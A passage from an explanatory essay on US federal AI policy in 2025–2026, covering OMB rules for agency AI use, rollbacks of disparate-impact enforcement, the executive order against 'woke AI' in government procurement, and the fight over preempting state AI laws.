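The chief AI officers kept their posts, but a White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk redefined them as "change agents and AI advocates". They are therefore supposed to both promote AI and restrain it. Biden's memorandum also gave them both roles, but with more emphasis on restraint.

### Whether agencies complied

FedScoop contacted 28 agencies about the new deadline, which passed in April 2026, for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required information for 90 high-impact uses, including software that helps doctors review colonoscopies, and had withdrawn four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed the independent review was unfinished.

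The Departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had published no update. Homeland Security's systems include Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration and other officers use to identify people by photographing them. A right to appeal matters most for systems like this, because a false match could lead to a wrongful arrest.

Other agencies reclassified their systems. The Department of Energy decided that two Microsoft Copilot assistants were not high-impact after all, so it did not have to apply the minimum practices to them. The decision may well be correct, since an assistant that drafts emails does not decide anything about the public. But such rulings are common. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), an unofficial count of the government's 2025 list, found 445 high-impact uses and another 110 that OMB presumed were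 high-impact but agencies ruled were not.

### Discrimination without intent

The largest substantive change concerned discrimination. In 2024 OMB required agencies to check whether a rights-impacting system worked worse for some demographic groups, and to reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or "harmful bias". In 2025 it removed the words "equity" and "bias". Agencies must still look for violations of civil rights law and take "appropriate" steps against them. Friedler and Selbst argue that this vague instruction lets officials claim to have done enough while doing little.

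In 2025 OMB also changed an item in its 2024 list of risks from AI outputs that "have a discriminatory effect" to outputs that "discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic", such as race or sex.

American law distinguishes between two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a rule that appears neutral but harms one group more than another without a good enough reason. Suppose an employer's software accepts 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The women's rate is 70% of the men's, and federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat anything below 80% as evidence of disparate impact. The employer then has to show that the software's criteria are relevant to the job, even if nobody proves that the employer meant to exclude women.

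Software can easily discriminate in this way without using anyone's sex or race. It may penalise gaps in employment, which are more common among mothers, or favour certain postcodes. Friedler and Selbst therefore consider disparate impact much more important than disparate treatment for AI.

In April 2025, less than three weeks after the new memorandum, Trump signed EO 14281, in which he declared that disparate-impact liability "violates our Constitution" and told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. The federal employment regulator then moved to close complaints that were based only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department repealed its rules against unintentional discrimination by organisations that receive federal money.

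Trump could not repeal the statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and people can still sue under it. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let job applicants over 40 pursue a joint claim that Workday's screening software had rejected them disproportionately. Employers' main legal duty therefore remained, but the government largely stopped enforcing it. Applicants who cannot afford a lawyer, or who never learn that software rejected them, have lost the most.

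The White House's July 2025 Action Plan also recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies published in January 2023. One passage in the guide recommends that organisations prioritise diversity and inclusion in their workforce. NIST had not replaced the guide by late 2025, and it is unclear whether it has finished a revision since.

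The edits to NIST's guide would not remove any federal duty. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, so a company can follow the guide and do very little. But the edits could matter indirectly, through state law. Texas, for example, gives companies a legal defence if they follow the latest version of NIST's companion guide on generative AI.

### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed EO 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which turned the complaints about Google's Gemini and left-leaning chatbots into terms for government contracts. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), agencies may buy only large language models developed according to two principles: truth-seeking, which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and ideological neutrality. A developer may not deliberately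 build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user can readily see them or asks for them, for example by requesting a campaign speech.

The order covers only the AI that the government buys, but a company might change a model for all its users to avoid maintaining a separate version for the government.

OMB explained how to apply the principles in December, in OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

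- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, the system or its data
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency that needs more assurance can also ask for the hidden instructions that steer the model, the results of tests for political bias, and any changes the company made to satisfy foreign regulators. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract, and under Trump's order it may also have to pay for removing the model. OMB gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Its guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

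OMB's requirements are lighter than the order's title suggests, since most of them are for documents that large developers already publish. Hickok (2026) criticises OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for scrutinising existing contracts too weakly. OMB wants agencies to add the new terms to those contracts where practicable, and in any case before extending them.

Even so, the terms are binding, unlike the NIST guidance that Ted Cruz's staff had called a step towards censorship. Trump's order is openly meant to change the output of AI models, at least those the government buys. Its defenders can reply that a government, like any customer, may choose the product it wants, and that this does not restrict what citizens may read.

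OMB set no passing score for neutrality, so two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. It suggests pairs of prompts on political topics as one example of a bias test, the method Anthropic used in its 2025 comparison of chatbots. Such a test can measure whether a model helps both sides equally, but a model that refused every request would also treat both sides equally while being useless.

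The two principles can also conflict. Suppose one user asks for an article arguing that vaccines cause autism, and another asks for one arguing that they do not. A model that treats the requests identically will mislead the first user, while one that adds a correction to the first article favours one side of a political dispute. Testers can measure accuracy where the facts are known and equal treatment where they are not, but they first have to decide which questions belong in which group. Trump made some of those decisions in the order by listing "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the ideas that models should not incorporate, though many social scientists would consider both to be subjects for research.

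### The attempt to stop state laws

Congress had passed no general AI law, so states wrote their own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop them from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, as part of Trump's budget bill. Several AI companies had asked for this kind of preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Senators changed the ban into a condition for receiving certain federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned the deal and proposed removing the ban. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

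Opposition to preemption was less widespread than that vote suggests. Cruz, who had led the campaign for the ban, voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed. Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass preemption, through the annual defence bill, but failed.

Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some of their broadband funding. He also asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require AI to alter truthful answers.

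An executive order cannot cancel a state law; only Congress, a federal agency with power from Congress, a court or the state itself can. The Justice Department could argue that a state law unconstitutionally burdens trade between states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win by upholding a California law that applied to pork from other states. The order's threat to state funding may have more effect, because a state has to consider it even if courts would eventually reject the order.

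Trump's main example was a 2024 Colorado law that required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in areas such as hiring and lending. He argued that the law might force models to produce false results to avoid different outcomes for different groups. This can happen when two groups repay loans at different rates, because a lender that approves them equally may have to ignore useful information. But unequal results can also come from poor data about one group, and correcting that data makes a model fairer and more accurate.

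Colorado postponed its law and then repealed it. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the administration still cited the law in a new proposal against state AI rules in July 2026. The repeal gave Trump the result he wanted, but Colorado's businesses and governor had already complained about the law before his order.

Other states kept regulating AI. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly doing so, six months after the president had warned them not to. Congress has not overridden any of the laws in this table, which is not exhaustive.

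| State law | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | January 2026 |
| California, SB 243 | Companion chatbots disclose that they are AI and follow a plan for users who mention suicide | January 2026 |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | Employers tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, and avoid discriminatory effects | January 2026 |
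| Texas, HB 149 | No AI built to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm or crime | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | January 2027 |

Illinois forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, even if unintended, while Texas requires proof of intent. Illinois employers can therefore still be liable for disparate impact, which federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing.

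### Preemption in exchange for federal rules

Supporters of preemption offered almost no federal rules to replace the state laws in 2025, but began to offer some in 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the June draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Large developers would have to address catastrophic risks and disclose them. In return, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording threatens California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act more than Illinois's law on employers' use of AI. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

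Senators discussed a stronger exchange in September. Their draft would give AI companies a duty of care (a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm) and let the government block unsafe models. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would also override state AI laws. Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, would override some state laws too, though the company promised to rewrite a passage it admitted was imprecise.

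According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), published in late September, Congress could plausibly pass only a weak measure on AI's electricity costs before the midterm elections. In early December, there was still no federal law to replace state laws.

Preemption might not protect companies as much as they hope, because states can also sue under older laws. On 14 October, attorneys general from eight states sued OpenAI, claiming that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that the states relied on laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. A ban on state laws about AI development would not obviously stop such a case, because the laws the states used apply to any company that misleads its customers.

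### Continuity or rupture

Published judgements of the whole shift depend a good deal on which policies people examined. Siddiqui and colleagues saw mostly a change of framing in mid-2025 and cited the chip controls as evidence. Friedler and Selbst found continuity in the rules for agencies, as did Brookings. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that OMB had kept a significant number of Biden's practices, and took this as a sign of wide support for guardrails. By contrast, Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute saw a complete turnaround in Vance's Paris speech, and Axios wrote that Trump had dismantled every meaningful safety effort of the Biden years.

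Friedler and Selbst's explanation for the continuity makes it less reassuring. They call the OMB memoranda "intermediate instruments", which turn general principles into instructions that officials can follow and OMB can check. Agencies reported more than 2,000 uses of AI in 2024, so any president would need such instructions. If that is right, the survival of impact assessments and chief AI officers shows that a large government needs procedures, not that Biden and Trump wanted those procedures to protect the same people. The strongest evidence of rupture is the same article's findings on notice, opting out and disparate impact.

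In October 2024 the Biden White House announced that agencies had finished more than 100 of EO 14110's tasks on time. Many were one-time tasks, such as writing guidance or appointing an official, that repealing the order could not undo. Counting repealed provisions would therefore exaggerate the change between the two periods. But agencies can ignore old guidance and give an office new work, so counting the surviving offices and documents would understate it.

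The evidence from April 2026 has the same problem. Biden's deadline for the minimum practices was 1 December 2024, seven weeks before he left office, and agencies had been preparing since March 2024. The safeguards that Veterans Affairs reported for its 90 high-impact systems may result as much from Biden's deadline as from Trump's.
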